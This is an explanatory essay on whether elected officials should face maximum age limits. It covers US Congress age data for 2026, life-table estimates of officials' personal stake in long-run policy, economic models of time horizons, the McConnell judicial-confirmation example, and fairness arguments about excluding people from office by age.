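# Age limits in government and decisions whose consequences officials will not live to see

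## Old officials, long-run decisions and what an age limit is

An age limit in government is a rule that bars people from a public office because they are too young or too old. The United States Constitution sets minimum ages of 25 for the House of Representatives, 30 for the Senate and 35 for the presidency, but no maximum. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, cites these minimums in suggesting a maximum age of 80 for Congress. Many senior officials, in the United States and elsewhere, are now in their seventies and eighties, and some of what they decide on public debt, energy, war, climate and artificial intelligence will have most of its effects after they die. Part of the case for a maximum age is that people choose more carefully when they will have to live with the results, and a legislator of 82 mostly will not. The rest of the case concerns failing health and the scarcity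 of young people in power, and it depends on different evidence.

### Who holds power in 2026

When the 119th Congress opened in January 2025, the average representative was 57.9 years old and the average senator 63.9, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Membership of the 119th Congress* (2025). Both averages had changed little over the previous three Congresses. A year later, NBC News counted 24 members aged 80 or older, 13 of whom were running again (Nitzberg, *Congress has two dozen lawmakers 80 or older*, 2026). The oldest is Chuck Grassley, a Republican senator from Iowa, who is 93.

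Some of the oldest members of Congress hold the posts with the most influence over legislation. Maxine Waters, the top Democrat on the House Financial Services Committee, was 87 and the committee's Republican chair was 68 when the Leadership Now Project, a group of current and former executives, compared members' ages in *Congress needs a Succession Plan*. Many senior Democrats on House committees were 20 to 30 years older than their committee's average member. Seniority explains much of this. James Curry, a political scientist, told Roll Call for *Congress’ wide age gap comes into focus* (2026) that members who stay longer are more likely to get a committee chair or a leadership post, which gives them a reason to run again.

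The elections of November 2026 brought many new members into Congress but barely lowered the Senate's average age. The Senate is heading for its largest freshman class since 1946 and the House for its largest since 1992, Green and Hunter reported in *Congress gets a historic overhaul from every direction* (2026). Nancy Pelosi, Steny Hoyer, Mitch McConnell and Dick Durbin are leaving after about forty years or more, and six members died in office during the two-year Congress. Yet the new Senate will be less than a year younger on average than the last one was at its start, according to the New York Times analysis quoted in Political Wire's *The Senate’s Average Age Barely Budges* (2026). The 79 senators who stay will each be two years older when the next Congress opens, which adds about 1.6 years to the average. The average falls only if replacing the other 21 with newcomers lowers it by more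 than that.

Donald Trump turned 80 in June 2026. Pew Research Center's *As Trump turns 80, who are the oldest* (2026) compared the leaders of 186 countries and found only 16 older than Trump. The oldest was Paul Biya of Cameroon, at 93, and the youngest was Balen Shah of Nepal, at 36. The median age was 63. Narendra Modi of India is now 76, Vladimir Putin of Russia 74 and Xi Jinping of China 73. According to an April column, QOSHE's *Ageing of power and the youthification of politics* (2026), the leaders of major economies are the oldest they have been since at least 1901. Not all of this reflects what voters want, since seven of the ten oldest leaders govern countries classed as "not free" by Freedom House, which rates political rights. Biya has been president for nearly 44 years.

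US legislators are older than those in other rich democracies. Drutman notes in *Why America Has the World's Oldest Politicians* that 40 per cent of US representatives are over 60, almost twice the share in the next-oldest country of the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy states. The magazine Reason reports from international data that the US Senate has the highest average age of any directly elected upper chamber in the world. The UK Parliament estimates that British MPs elected in 2024 averaged about 48, ten years younger than US representatives. Cabinets also vary in age. In 2022 their average age ranged from 45 in Denmark to 65 in Japan, according to the OECD.

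### Three complaints and the rules that answer them

Critics of old officials tend to combine three complaints: that these officials have no stake in the future, that their abilities may be failing, and that they take up seats the young should have. One of these complaints can apply to an official even when the others don't.

An official's stake in a decision is the part of its later benefits and harms that falls on that official personally. An 82-year-old senator who votes to borrow heavily benefits from what the money buys this year but will probably not live to pay the taxes that service the debt. This objection to old officials applies even to those in perfect health, and it doesn't have to mean that old people should have no voice. The New York Times opinion article *Older Americans Are Hoarding Americas Potential* (2026) calls for older people to give up some of their wealth and power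 but still grants that they deserve a say over the future.

News coverage of old officials focuses on failing ability. McConnell, then 84, went into hospital in June 2026 and was still there nearly a month later, and Reason reported that bills needing his vote had stalled. Younger officials fall ill too. WHYY's *Should there be political age limits?* (2026) mentions Tom Kean Jr., a congressman in his fifties who missed four months of work because of depression. In the Harvard Gazette's *Why we need to break the grip of ‘oldigarchy’* (2026), a sharp critic of rule by the old calls the decline of politicians a genuine problem but denies that it is the main effect of ageing on politics.

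The complaint that young people are under-represented applies to a legislature as a whole, not to any single member. Worldwide, 2.8% of members of parliament are aged 30 or under, while nearly 20% of people are between 18 and 30, according to *Youth participation in national parliaments* (Joshi, 2026), a report for the Inter-Parliamentary Union. OECD figures show that young people's share of seats is 29 percentage points below their share of the population in the United States, Israel and Türkiye, and one point below in Germany.

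An upper age limit bars people above a set age from standing for an office, being appointed to it or staying in it. North Dakota's voters passed one for congressional candidates in 2024, as Semafor's *Debatable* (2025) notes. Mandatory retirement is an upper age limit that removes a sitting office-holder at a set age. The British government has proposed it for the House of Lords, the unelected upper chamber, though Full Fact's *Government Tracker* (2026) showed that this was still undecided in July. If a limit of 80 applies only to candidates, a senator elected at 79 can serve until 85, whereas mandatory retirement at 80 would end that term after a year.

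A minimum age, such as the Senate's 30, bars people who are too young. A term limit caps how long one person may hold an office, regardless of age. The US limits presidents to two terms but sets no term limit for members of Congress, although House Republicans limit the terms of their own committee leaders.

An upper age limit best fits the complaint that old officials have little stake in the future, because it removes the people with the fewest years left. Age is only a proxy for failing ability, so a limit of 80 would remove an able 80-year-old and keep an impaired 60-year-old. A medical test or a duty to disclose illness would address ability more directly but not stake, since a healthy 85-year-old still has few years to live. A term limit doesn't address stake either if voters choose a 75-year-old newcomer.

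For the young, the effect of an age limit depends on who fills the vacated seats. Newly elected representatives averaged 50.2 years in January 2025 and newly elected senators 55.1, according to the Congressional Research Service, so a rule that retired everyone over 80 would mostly replace people in their eighties with people in their fifties. Drutman blames the electoral system for the shortage of young members, because a party that can run only one candidate in a district tends to pick someone established, while a party that runs a list can include younger people. Lower minimum ages and youth quotas address the shortage more directly. In 69.7% of the chambers that Joshi examined, some citizens are old enough to vote but too young to serve.

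Term limits may help too, but the evidence is weaker than it first appears. Joshi reports that members aged 40 or under hold 29.7% of seats in single and lower chambers with term limits, compared with a world average of 19.0%. That average includes upper chambers, whose members are much older. The average for all single and lower chambers is 21.4%, which reduces the gap from 10.7 percentage points to 8.3. Countries with term limits may also differ in other ways, such as having younger populations, so the limits may not explain all of the remaining gap.

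### Age, generation and years in office

Suppose that in 2026 a 75-year-old senator votes against a carbon tax and a 40-year-old senator votes for it. The difference could come from how many years each has left to live. It could also come from when they were born, since the older senator was born in 1951 and finished school before most people had heard of global warming. Time in office could matter too. If the older senator entered Congress at 40 and the younger one arrived last year, the older one has 35 years of alliances, donors and committee rank to protect. The votes alone don't show which of these differences mattered.

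An age effect is a difference that comes from being at a certain point in life, so it changes as a person grows older. A cohort effect comes from when a person was born and schooled, and it stays with that generation. Stockemer and Sundström, in *Age representation in parliaments*, observe that age is unlike gender or ethnicity because everyone who is young eventually stops being young. Their examples of how opinion varies with age seem to include both effects. Elderly people's support for higher pensions looks like an age effect, so today's young will probably come to share it. Young Europeans' greater support for same-sex marriage looks more like a cohort effect, so they may well keep it as they age.

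Data from a single year cannot separate the effects of age and generation, because age is just the current year minus the year of birth. Following the same people over decades helps, since their age rises while their year of birth stays fixed, but events such as a war or a recession can also shift opinion at every age during that time. Length of service is easier to isolate. Comparing newcomers aged 45 with newcomers aged 70 holds it at zero, but any difference between the groups could still come from age, generation or both.

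Such comparisons are hard to make in Congress because so many of its old members came in young. Grassley won a House seat at 41, in 1974, and has been in Congress ever since. Ron Wyden and Edward Markey, now long-serving senators, first won House seats at 30 and 31. Roll Call quotes Jon Ossoff, the youngest senator at 39, complaining about both age and length of service. He described a chamber of people for whom parenting is a distant memory and who "have been senators for decades".

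The right rule depends on why old officials might neglect the future. If the cause is that they have few years left, an upper age limit would make a difference for as long as it was in force, because each generation reaches the limit in turn. If the cause is the generation they belong to, the limit only speeds up a change that deaths and retirements would have brought anyway. By 2061, today's 40-year-olds will be 75, and the same limit would be removing the people whose views its supporters had wanted in office. If the cause is long service, an age limit would miss a 65-year-old senator who took office at 30.

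### Years left, set against the length of decisions

Government life tables give a rough estimate of how much longer an official can expect to live. The averages below come from *United States Life Tables, 2024* (Arias, Xu and Tejada-Vera, 2026). Each chance of survival is the number of people still alive at the later age divided by the number alive at the earlier one. The two entries that run past age 100 use the Social Security Administration's *Actuarial Life Table*.

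| Age now | Average years left | Men | Women | Alive in 10 years | Alive in 20 years | Alive in 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 41.0 | 39.0 | 42.9 | 97% | 92% | 81% |
| 60 | 23.6 | 22.1 | 24.9 | 88% | 67% | 29% |
| 75 | 12.5 | 11.6 | 13.2 | 62% | 14% | under 1% |
| 80 | 9.4 | 8.6 | 9.9 | 44% | 4% | under 1% |

These figures are averages for the whole population, and they apply 2024 death rates to every later year, so they leave out future medical progress. Senior officials are also better educated than most people and probably get better care. Their chances of survival are likely to be somewhat better than the table shows, though hardly by enough to change the overall pattern.

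Most old senators will live to the end of the term they are elected to. According to the Social Security Administration's figures, a man of 75 has about a 76% chance of living through a six-year Senate term, and a woman of 75 has about an 82% chance. At 80, the chances are about 63% for men and 71% for women.

The effects of large public decisions can outlast the officials who make them. A new nuclear reactor in the United States gets a first licence for 40 years, often with extensions afterwards, and it must be built before it can operate. An official who is 40 when the plant is approved has a fair chance of seeing most of its working life, while one who is 75 will probably see little more than its opening. Pension promises last even longer. A public employee hired at 25 will live another 55 years on average, so a promise made in 2026 will still be costing money around 2081.

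An official's age makes the most difference to their personal stake in a decision when the consequences are roughly ten to fifty years away. Climate change has consequences both within that range and beyond it. A 40-year-old has a 92% chance of being alive in twenty years, when today's energy policy will have shaped a good part of the power supply, and a 75-year-old has a 14% chance. But much of the carbon dioxide emitted this year will still be in the air in 2100, when the 40-year-old would be 114. Age makes no difference to an official's personal stake in a rise in sea level in 2150, because no one now old enough to sit in the Senate will be alive then.

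## The argument that decision-makers should live with the results

Critics of old governments infer that a 75-year-old official, who is very unlikely to see how a thirty-year policy turns out, will care less about the outcome than a 40-year-old. In the Prindle Institute's *Aging Empires*, an essay on the ethics of age limits, the worry takes the form of a question: why plan fifty years ahead if you won't be around to see the consequences? Written out, the argument has four steps:

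1. People give more weight to consequences that will fall on them personally.
2. Old officials will die before the late consequences of their decisions arrive.
3. Old officials therefore give those consequences too little weight.
4. Younger officials, who have longer to live, would therefore make better long-run decisions.

### Self-interest in office

The economist Mancur Olson (1993), in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, built a theory around a remark by a villager in southern Italy. The villager favoured monarchy because a king owns his country and, like the owner of a house, "when the wiring is wrong, he fixes it". Olson saw some truth in this, because a ruler who expects to reign for decades can tax his subjects' income and so profits when they prosper. If he takes a third of any increase in national income, he gains by spending on roads and courts until the last dollar adds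 only three dollars to that income. A ruler who thinks only about getting through the next year does better by defaulting on his debts, printing money and seizing any asset worth more than the tax it would bring in that year. Olson remarks that subjects therefore have good reason to wish their king a long life.

The king collects a third of the gain from a good road, while a senator gains about as much from a carbon tax as any other citizen. Olson himself points out that someone in a society of a million people receives about a millionth of the gain from a public good but bears the whole burden of whatever they do to provide it. A senator who loses an election over a carbon tax bears that loss alone. Living another thirty years would add only a little to the senator's tiny share of the benefit, hardly enough to make up for a lost seat.

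Legislators respond to what will happen to them and their families. In *No Kin in the Game*, McGuirk, Hilger and Miller (2017) studied votes on conscription in the US Congress between 1917 and 1974, a period that covers both world wars, Korea and Vietnam. They compared legislators who had draft-age sons with those who had daughters of the same age, assuming that a child's sex is effectively random. Those with sons were 7 to 11 percentage points less likely to vote for conscription, which got 58% of votes on average.

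A year after a son grew too old for the draft, the average legislator was 12.7 percentage points more likely to vote for conscription than a year before. This change is more telling because if having a son at risk had simply taught these legislators more about the costs of war, their opposition should have lasted. In a separate comparison of legislators whose children were just under or just over the upper age for the draft, support was 18.8 points higher among those whose sons had passed it. There was no significant difference at that age for legislators with an only daughter.

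These results support the first step of the argument, but the harm was the possible death of a child within a few years, a much more vivid threat than a warmer climate in 2056. Nor did a personal stake make the legislators better representatives. McGuirk and colleagues treat it as a conflict of interest, and they find that during the First World War, when conscription was popular, legislators with draft-age sons were less likely to win re-election. People with a stake in a decision protect that stake, which helps the public only when the public shares their interests.

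Life tables support the second step of the argument. The Star's *The age of gerontocracy* (2026) criticizes world leaders for setting most of their climate deadlines for 2050 or 2070, when most of the present generation will not be around. Today's median national leader would be 87 in 2050 and 107 in 2070. But the late dates are poor evidence that leaders delayed action because of their age, since replacing a country's power stations and vehicles takes decades whoever is in charge.

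### A policy that pays off in thirty years

Whether a short remaining life leads an official to neglect the future depends on how selfish and patient the official is, and on when the consequences arrive. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a policy costs 10 now and yields 20 in thirty years, and that the official's personal share of the cost equals their share of the benefit. This setup favors the argument because it leaves out the risk of losing an election.

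A purely self-interested official values the 20 less today because it comes later and because the official may die first. The discount rate is the yearly rate at which a person gives less weight to later benefits and harms. At a rate of 1%, the 20 is worth 20 ÷ 1.01³⁰, or about 14.8, to someone certain to receive it. A 40-year-old has roughly a 0.8 chance of living another thirty years, so the yield is worth 14.8 × 0.8, or about 11.9, and the 40-year-old accepts because that is more than 10. A 75-year-old refuses, because with less than one chance in a hundred of living that long, the yield is worth almost nothing.

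Few people are that selfish. Let *w* be the weight an official gives to benefits that other people will enjoy after the official's death, from 0 (ignoring them) to 1 (counting them as much as the official's own). If *S* is the official's chance of surviving, the yield is worth 14.8 × (*S* + (1 − *S*) × *w*) to the official. The 75-year-old accepts if *w* is at least 0.67, or about two-thirds of the weight given to the official's own benefits.

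| Age now | Chance of living 30 years | Value of the yield at 1%, if selfish | Weight on later people needed to accept at 1% | Value of the yield at 4%, if selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.80 | 11.9 | none | 4.9 |
| 50 | 0.64 | 9.5 | about 0.1 | 3.9 |
| 60 | 0.29 | 4.3 | 0.54 | 1.8 |
| 75 | under 0.01 | under 0.15 | 0.67 | under 0.1 |

The survival chances come from the 2024 US life tables, and the one for a 50-year-old combines the figures for ages 40 and 60. A selfish 50-year-old also refuses the policy. Newly elected US representatives are about 50 on average, so replacing a selfish 75-year-old with a selfish newcomer of average age would not change this vote. However, the newcomer would need very little concern for other people to accept the policy, while the 75-year-old would need a lot.

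At a discount rate of 4%, the 40-year-old also refuses, because the yield is worth only 4.9 to them. An official of any age who gives full weight to people living later refuses too, since at that rate the 20 is worth only 6.2 even to someone certain to receive it. For this policy, the selfish 40-year-old and the selfish 75-year-old decide differently only if their discount rate is below about 1.6%. The calculation assumes that both officials have the same rate. Whether people become more or less patient as they age is a question for experiments and surveys.

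The delay matters as much as the rate. If the 20 arrived in ten years instead of thirty, the selfish 75-year-old would accept at 1%, because he or she would have a 62% chance of being alive, making it worth about 11.2. If it arrived in twenty years, it would be worth about 15.1 to the 40-year-old and 2.3 to the 75-year-old. At fifty years, the 40-year-old has about a 27% chance of being alive, and the policy would have to yield more than 60 to be worth the cost. At a hundred years, a selfish official of either age would give the yield no weight.

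The argument works only for officials who care mainly about themselves, and only for consequences roughly ten to fifty years away, where age changes an official's personal stake. An official who gives full weight to later people has the same reason to accept the policy at 75 as at 40. For consequences further away, a younger official is no better than an older one unless the younger one also cares more about people not yet born, and having more years left to live doesn't make an official care more about them.

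### Old men in a hurry

The Financial Times columnist Janan Ganesh made a different case against old leaders in a 2025 column called "The World is Run by Old Men in a Hurry". In the passage that Kellerman quotes in *No Country for Old Men?*, Ganesh says the problem is "their incentives" rather than their health. He argues that old leaders have little time left to make a mark and "won't have decades of retirement" in which to live with the results of a disaster. He notes that more than half the world's population lives under men older than Ronald Reagan was when he first became president, at 69.

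The four-step argument implies that old leaders will neglect policies whose benefits come late, whereas Ganesh expects old leaders to be too bold. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an invasion would bring a leader renown worth 10 but carries an even chance of a disgrace that subtracts 1 for every year the leader has left. A 40-year-old can expect 41 more years, so the expected penalty is 20.5 and invading isn't worth it. A 75-year-old can expect 12.5 more years, so the expected penalty is 6.25 and the leader invades.

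But the leaders Ganesh describes want to leave a mark that outlasts them. A leader who cares about being admired in fifty years should also care about being despised then, even if they will die soon. The argument therefore holds only for leaders who want fame more than they fear infamy, or who can't imagine failing. Such leaders surely exist, but it's not obvious that age produces them. Sidar discusses Ganesh's column in the newsletter *The Age Trap* and runs into the same difficulty. Sidar suggests that a 45-year-old might think about what a war means for their grandchildren, while a 78-year-old might think only of the next headline or history book. But the 78-year-old is much more likely to have grandchildren, and most history books about a leader come out after the leader's death, so a leader who thinks about them is thinking beyond their own lifetime.

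Having few years left to live can make a gamble attractive to ordinary people as well as rulers. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers only the interests of people alive now and finds that developing superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field) is often worth even a high risk of catastrophe.

### Ambition and the next election

Officials can lose their stake in the future by losing office as well as by dying. In *No Country for Old Men*, Jong-A-Pin and Mierau (2022) model a dictator who has to spread a country's resources over the length of his reign. In the model, economic growth falls when he plans less far ahead, and the effect is the same whether he expects to die soon or to be overthrown. A 45-year-old dictator who fears a coup could therefore govern more short-sightedly than a secure 75-year-old one.

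Elected politicians face a milder version of the same risk every few years. Olson thought democratic leaders perhaps had even shorter time horizons than the typical autocrat, which makes democracies a good deal less efficient. In his account, secure democracies make up for this through courts and predictable successions, which let people sign very long contracts and set up trusts for their great-grandchildren. On this view, much of the long-term planning in a democracy depends on its institutions rather than on how long its leaders expect to live.

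Elections matter most to politicians with long careers ahead. Economists call a politician's wish for re-election or higher office "career concerns", and it can favour quick, visible results. In *Old and Young Politicians*, Alesina, Cassidy and Troiano list five reasons why young politicians might govern differently from old ones. The young have longer careers ahead, longer lives ahead and perhaps more energy. People who enter politics young may also differ from those who enter late, and politicians of different ages have different connections. The first two reasons can conflict, because a young politician who will be around for decades has some reason to prefer long-term policies but may prefer short-term ones in order to keep winning elections.

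Worry about young men's ambition dates back at least to 180 BC, when Rome passed the *lex Villia annalis*, a law setting minimum ages for its magistrates. Alesina and colleagues report that the established elite thought young leaders were too keen on personal advancement and too eager to copy Scipio Africanus, who had become consul at 30.

Career concerns can reverse the result of the worked example, in which the selfish 40-year-old gained 1.9 (11.9 minus 10) from the thirty-year policy. Suppose that voters will feel the policy's burden before the next election and see none of the benefit. If the 40-year-old values the rest of a political career at 30, and supporting the policy lowers the chance of keeping that career by ten percentage points, the expected loss is 3. That exceeds the gain of 1.9, so the official now votes no. A 75-year-old who is about to retire has no career to lose, and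 will still vote for the policy if they give later people's interests at least 0.67 times the weight of their own.

An official with no further ambition can accept short-term pain without fear of the voters, which is the main theoretical reason to expect good long-run decisions from officials near the end of their careers. But the same freedom can make bad politicians behave worse. In the standard model of elections that McGuirk and colleagues use, good politicians serve the voters because they want to, and some bad ones imitate them to keep their seats. In a last term, a good politician can do something useful but unpopular, while a bad one no longer has a reason to pretend. Which effect is larger depends on the kind of politician the voters have chosen.

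Old age and a last term also don't always coincide. More than half of the members of Congress aged 80 or older in NBC News's count were running again, so they still had an election to win but few years left to see the results of their decisions. Under the theory, that is the worst combination. A term-limited 45-year-old governor may have decades left to live with the results and no more voters to please, although such a governor may well be hoping to run for the Senate.

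Dahis, de las Heras and Saavedra (2023), in *Young Politicians and Long-Term Policy*, also point to schooling, since younger politicians learned more about climate change in class. Because career concerns could outweigh a longer life ahead and better information, they conclude that theory alone can't predict whether a younger politician will do more to protect a forest. Studies of mayors in Italy and Brazil have reached different conclusions about whether ambition or the longer life ahead matters more.

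Officials who look far ahead may still make bad decisions. Millemaci, Monteforte and Temple (2025), in *Have Autocrats Governed for the Long Term?*, distinguish how far ahead a government looks from how much it cares about its citizens. An autocrat may plan for decades without making his people's welfare a priority, while an elected government may care about its people but look no further than the next election. They also cite the economist James Robinson's objection to Olson that a ruler with an enormous stake in the economy may still wreck it, because the secure property rights and rule of law that help it grow can weaken his hold on power. An official who lives longer has more time to benefit from good policy, but also from holding on to power.

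### Stakes that outlast the official

In the conscription votes, the legislators were in no danger of being sent to fight, but their sons could be. If a son's safety can change a vote on war, a granddaughter's prospects might change a vote on debt or climate. A 75-year-old senator may well have a ten-year-old granddaughter who will be 40 when the thirty-year policy produces its benefits. Olson similarly argues that a king looks further ahead if he expects his heir to succeed him and cares about it, which may help explain why so many societies put up with hereditary rule even though the king's son was hardly ever the most talented person for the job.

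Having children is an imperfect substitute for having a personal stake in the public's future. A rich senator who worries about a granddaughter's future in a warming climate can leave her money and a house on high ground without voting for a carbon tax. The military draft was unusual because it directly threatened legislators' own sons, and legislators' opposition to it faded once their sons were safe.

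A senator who has spent forty years in a party may also want it to do well after they die, and many people hope to be remembered kindly. These attachments may grow stronger with age, even as the time left shrinks. Sunde, in *Does population aging erode democratic support?*, finds that people's support for democracy rises with age but falls as their expected death comes nearer. The results cover only one attitude among ordinary citizens, but they suggest that having lived a long time and having little time left can influence the same person in opposite directions. The four-step argument is based only on the time left.

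Mitch McConnell, the Republican senator from Kentucky, is the usual example of an old politician who planned far beyond his own life, and the Prindle Institute essay cites him as one. He has spent much of his career trying to make the federal courts more conservative. In 1987, when he was 45, Senate Democrats defeated Robert Bork's nomination to the Supreme Court. The Conversation's *As concern about Mitch McConnell’s health grows, his legacy remains strong* recounts McConnell's warning that a Republican Senate would do the same to a Democratic president's nominee. He carried out the threat 29 years later. After Justice Antonin Scalia died in February 2016, McConnell, by then majority leader, kept the seat empty for the rest of Barack Obama's presidency by refusing to confirm his nominee, Merrick Garland.

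Roll Call's *Mitch McConnell’s legacy in Senate sits in the nation’s courts* (2025) describes how McConnell changed the Senate's rules to lower the number of votes needed to confirm a Supreme Court justice, then made confirming judges his top priority. Donald Trump appointed 234 federal judges in his first term, including 54 to appeals courts and three to the Supreme Court. The last of the three, Amy Coney Barrett, joined the Court days before the 2020 election, when McConnell was 78.

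In 2018, Mitch McConnell ranked the confirmation of judges above the large tax bill his party had just passed. Political Wire's *McConnell Says Judges Are His Biggest Accomplishment* (2018) quotes his reason: "The things that will last the longest time, those are my top priorities." He pointed out that Congress had left its tax reform of thirty years earlier alone for only four years before the politics changed. Federal judges hold their posts for life. Amy Coney Barrett was 48 when she joined the Supreme Court and could still be there in the 2050s, when McConnell would be over 110.

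McConnell's career refutes the claim that old officials can't or won't plan past their own deaths, but it is much weaker evidence of what most of them do. He took up the cause in middle age and lived to enjoy some of the rewards, including the Supreme Court's decision to end the federal right to abortion. Not everyone thinks his long view served the country well. Brian Schatz, a Democratic senator, told Roll Call that he considers McConnell's record on the courts a blemish, though McConnell regards it as a gold star.

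The case also does not answer the complaint that old officials will not live with the results of their decisions. McConnell gave the distant future a great deal of weight, but younger people will live for decades under judges he helped choose, and he will not see those judges' later rulings. According to The Advocate's *Mitch McConnell finally returned to Senate* (2026), he returned in September 2026, at 84, three months after going into hospital, and cast the deciding vote for another judge, Matthew Byrne, who joined a federal court in Ohio.

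## Whether exclusion by age is fair and democratic

Even if old officials do neglect the future, an age limit ends an old person's chance to serve and stops voters from choosing that person. Samuel Moyn, a professor of law and history at Yale, thinks these losses are justified. He argues in *Gerontocracy in America* (2026) that the oldest Americans have a disproportionate share of power, and Semafor lists age caps for members of Congress among his remedies. Moyn also wants to explore extra votes for the young or for parents, which the University of Bath's *An egalitarian answer to gerontocracy* likens to the plural voting of nineteenth-century Europe. An argument for one of these reforms may not support the other, because a person who can't stand for office can still vote.

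### The vote and the seat

In 1970 Douglas Stewart, a visiting professor in San Diego, lost patience with the conservative retirees moving to Southern California. He proposed that everyone lose the vote at retirement or at 70, whichever came first, arguing that the old were "dangerously free from the consequences of their own political acts". The philosopher Philippe Van Parijs opens *The Disfranchisement of the Elderly, and Other Attempts to Secure Intergenerational Justice* (1998) with Stewart's article and takes the worry seriously. He assumes that each generation should leave the next no worse off and that ageing electorates may prevent this, then asks which changes to political institutions would help.

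Van Parijs only briefly considers an upper age limit for office, which he calls "hardly promising". Politicians of any age have to promise what voters want, and voters are getting older. In Belgium the median age of people entitled to vote was about 41 in 1980, and he expected it to reach 56 by 2050. A 40-year-old politician who needs the votes of 70-year-olds will protect their pensions. This is a good objection on issues that voters follow, as they usually do with pensions. It has less force for the many decisions that voters never hear about, and none for judges with life tenure, who don't face voters.

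He also concludes that taking the vote from the old is "definitely a bad idea". A new majority of younger voters might give the old less than justice requires, and he thinks politicians come closer to justice when everyone their decisions affect has a say. Excluding the old could also hurt people not yet born. Because the old have less to lose from a damaged planet and less to gain from the habits that damage it, they may judge more impartially. In a 1990 Swiss referendum on giving up nuclear power, support fell from 64% among voters under 30 to 32% among those in their fifties, then rose to 46% among the over-60s. This is only one vote, though, and support among the over-60s was still well below that of the youngest group.

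Poama and Volacu (2023), in *Too old to vote?*, look for the best democratic argument for reducing old people's voting power. They imagine Linda, a nurse on call, at a restaurant where each customer orders four small dishes. She may have to leave before the food arrives, so she chooses two and lets her niece and nephew choose the other two. Perhaps old voters should likewise have less say over a future they will mostly miss.

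The argument that old people have less at stake in an election can't justify taking away their vote, since most of them will live with the results for some years. Giving their votes less weight is also hard to justify, because nobody knows how to measure how much less a given election matters to a 75-year-old. Old voters are less likely than young ones to get another chance to help reverse a bad decision, which is a reason to give their votes more weight in some elections.

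If a person's say depended on expected years of life, race and sex would matter as well as age. Van Parijs points out that in the United States in the 1990s, a white man of 24 could expect to live another fifty years, as could a black man of only 16. A strict rule would have given black men fewer votes because they died younger, which he rejects as unacceptable. The same problem arises with limits on holding office. By the 2024 life tables, a woman of 80 has 9.9 years left on average, and a man has about that many at 78, so a limit based strictly on stake would retire men two years earlier than women. A single age limit for everyone avoids this but measures stake less precisely.

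Most of the other objections to taking away the vote don't apply to a limit on office. An 82-year-old who can't stand for the Senate can still vote for a 60-year-old who will defend pensions. Office is power over other people, and nobody has a right to hold it, only a right to ask the voters for it. So one can consistently reject Stewart's proposal and accept an upper age limit on office. But the argument from officials' personal stake in the future is also weaker than it looks, because voters may vote for their own interests, while a senator is supposed to act for a whole state. A senator who does that job properly will consider the state's future regardless of how long they expect to live.

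### What voters lose

Under an upper age limit, voters can't elect an 82-year-old even if they prefer that person to every other candidate. YES! Magazine's *Elders* objects to limits for this reason and gives the example of Bernie Sanders, who was very popular with young people when he ran for president at 75 and again at 79. A limit of 75, though meant to give young people more power, would have denied many young voters the candidate they most wanted.

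The usual reply is that voters have less choice than this suggests. Craig (2026), in *Age Limits for Federal Office Are Wildly Popular*, argues that most congressional seats are safe for one party and that primaries rarely threaten incumbents, because party organisations protect them. Most people who win an open seat can keep it for as long as they like. If that is right, the re-election of an 84-year-old doesn't show that the district wanted a representative of that age, and mandatory retirement would give its voters an open contest they might otherwise wait decades for.

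But the incumbency advantages Craig describes also protect a 55-year-old member, who could serve another twenty years under an age limit. A 76-year-old newcomer who beats several younger rivals in an open primary has none of these advantages, but the limit would also exclude them. Incumbency is a reason to limit long service, and it supports an age limit only to the extent that the oldest members are also the longest-serving, as they often are in Congress.

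Craig also argues, without relying on incumbency, that one district's choice can harm everyone else. In May 2025 the House passed its version of Donald Trump's tax and spending bill by a single vote, while three Democratic seats were empty because the members had died. Three more Democratic votes would have defeated the bill, even if two absent Republicans had voted for it. People across the country therefore had an interest in whom those three districts had elected. But the three members were 70, 75 and 77 when they died, so an age limit of 80 would have made no difference.

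Voters can also approve an age limit themselves, as North Dakota's did in 2024. This answers the objection that politicians are imposing the rule. But a statewide majority still overrides any district that would rather keep an 82-year-old incumbent, and the limit binds people who were too young to vote on it.

### Limits at both ends of life

Minimum ages already limit whom voters can elect. A 29-year-old can't become a US senator, however gifted. The Prindle Institute essay on age limits describes Esquire writer Michael Clinton, who calls complaints about old politicians ageism but would raise the minimum age for the presidency from 35 to 40. It's hard to see why a minimum age may exclude capable people for the sake of a simple rule but a maximum age may not.

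One objection to comparing maximum ages with existing minimum ages is that a maximum excludes people permanently, while a minimum only makes them wait. A capable 29-year-old will be eligible for the Senate next year, but a capable 81-year-old who is over a maximum age would never be eligible again. The maximum is therefore harsher on the individual, though it applies only after many years in which that person could have served. Another objection is that the comparison could equally support lowering the minimum ages. Someone who dislikes crude rules can oppose both, so only people who defend the present minimums have to explain why they reject a maximum.

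The comparison with the young is less convincing for voting. In *Justice, Symmetry, and Voting Rights Ceilings*, Volacu (2021) considers the argument that if children can't vote because of their limited abilities, mental decline should exclude old people too. He replies that this ignores differences between children and old people in politics. Most 80-year-olds can follow an election, unlike almost all five-year-olds. But the minimum ages for high office exclude adults of 29 and 34 who can follow politics, so they resemble an upper age limit much more than the voting age does.

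The objection that age is a crude proxy is stronger when age stands in for ability than when it stands in for a person's stake in the future. Lippert-Rasmussen (2023), in *Moral Equality and Age Discrimination*, observes that a 90-year-old airline pilot with the eyesight and reflexes of a 30-year-old would be no danger to anyone. Being 90 matters only because it usually comes with poorer eyesight and slower reflexes, and examiners can test for those directly. They can't easily test how many years someone has left, and few people would want a rule that removed a 50-year-old senator after a cancer diagnosis. Age is a rough guide to someone's stake in the future too, but any more exact measure would be intrusive and probably cruel.

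### Two lives from 20 to 85

Laws that bar people by race or sex usually bar them for life. Age limits are different, according to an article in the Canadian magazine Policy Options, because everyone who doesn't die early becomes old, so a rule about the old eventually treats everyone alike.

In a hypothetical country, legislators have always had to be at least 30 and under 75. Ruth is forty years older than Omar, and both live to 85. Only Ruth may serve when she is 60 and he is 20, and only Omar may serve when she is 80 and he is 40. In either year, the rule favours one of them. But between the ages of 20 and 85, each spends ten years too young, 45 years eligible and ten years too old, so the rule treats them equally over their whole lives.

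The limit even narrows the gap in years of eligibility between people who live long and people who die young. Someone who dies at 50 has had 20 years of eligibility. Ruth would have 55 years without an upper limit and has 45 with it, so the limit reduces the difference between them from 35 years to 25. The essay *Age-Weighted Voting* makes a similar point about elections, where people who die young get less voting power over their lives than people who die old.

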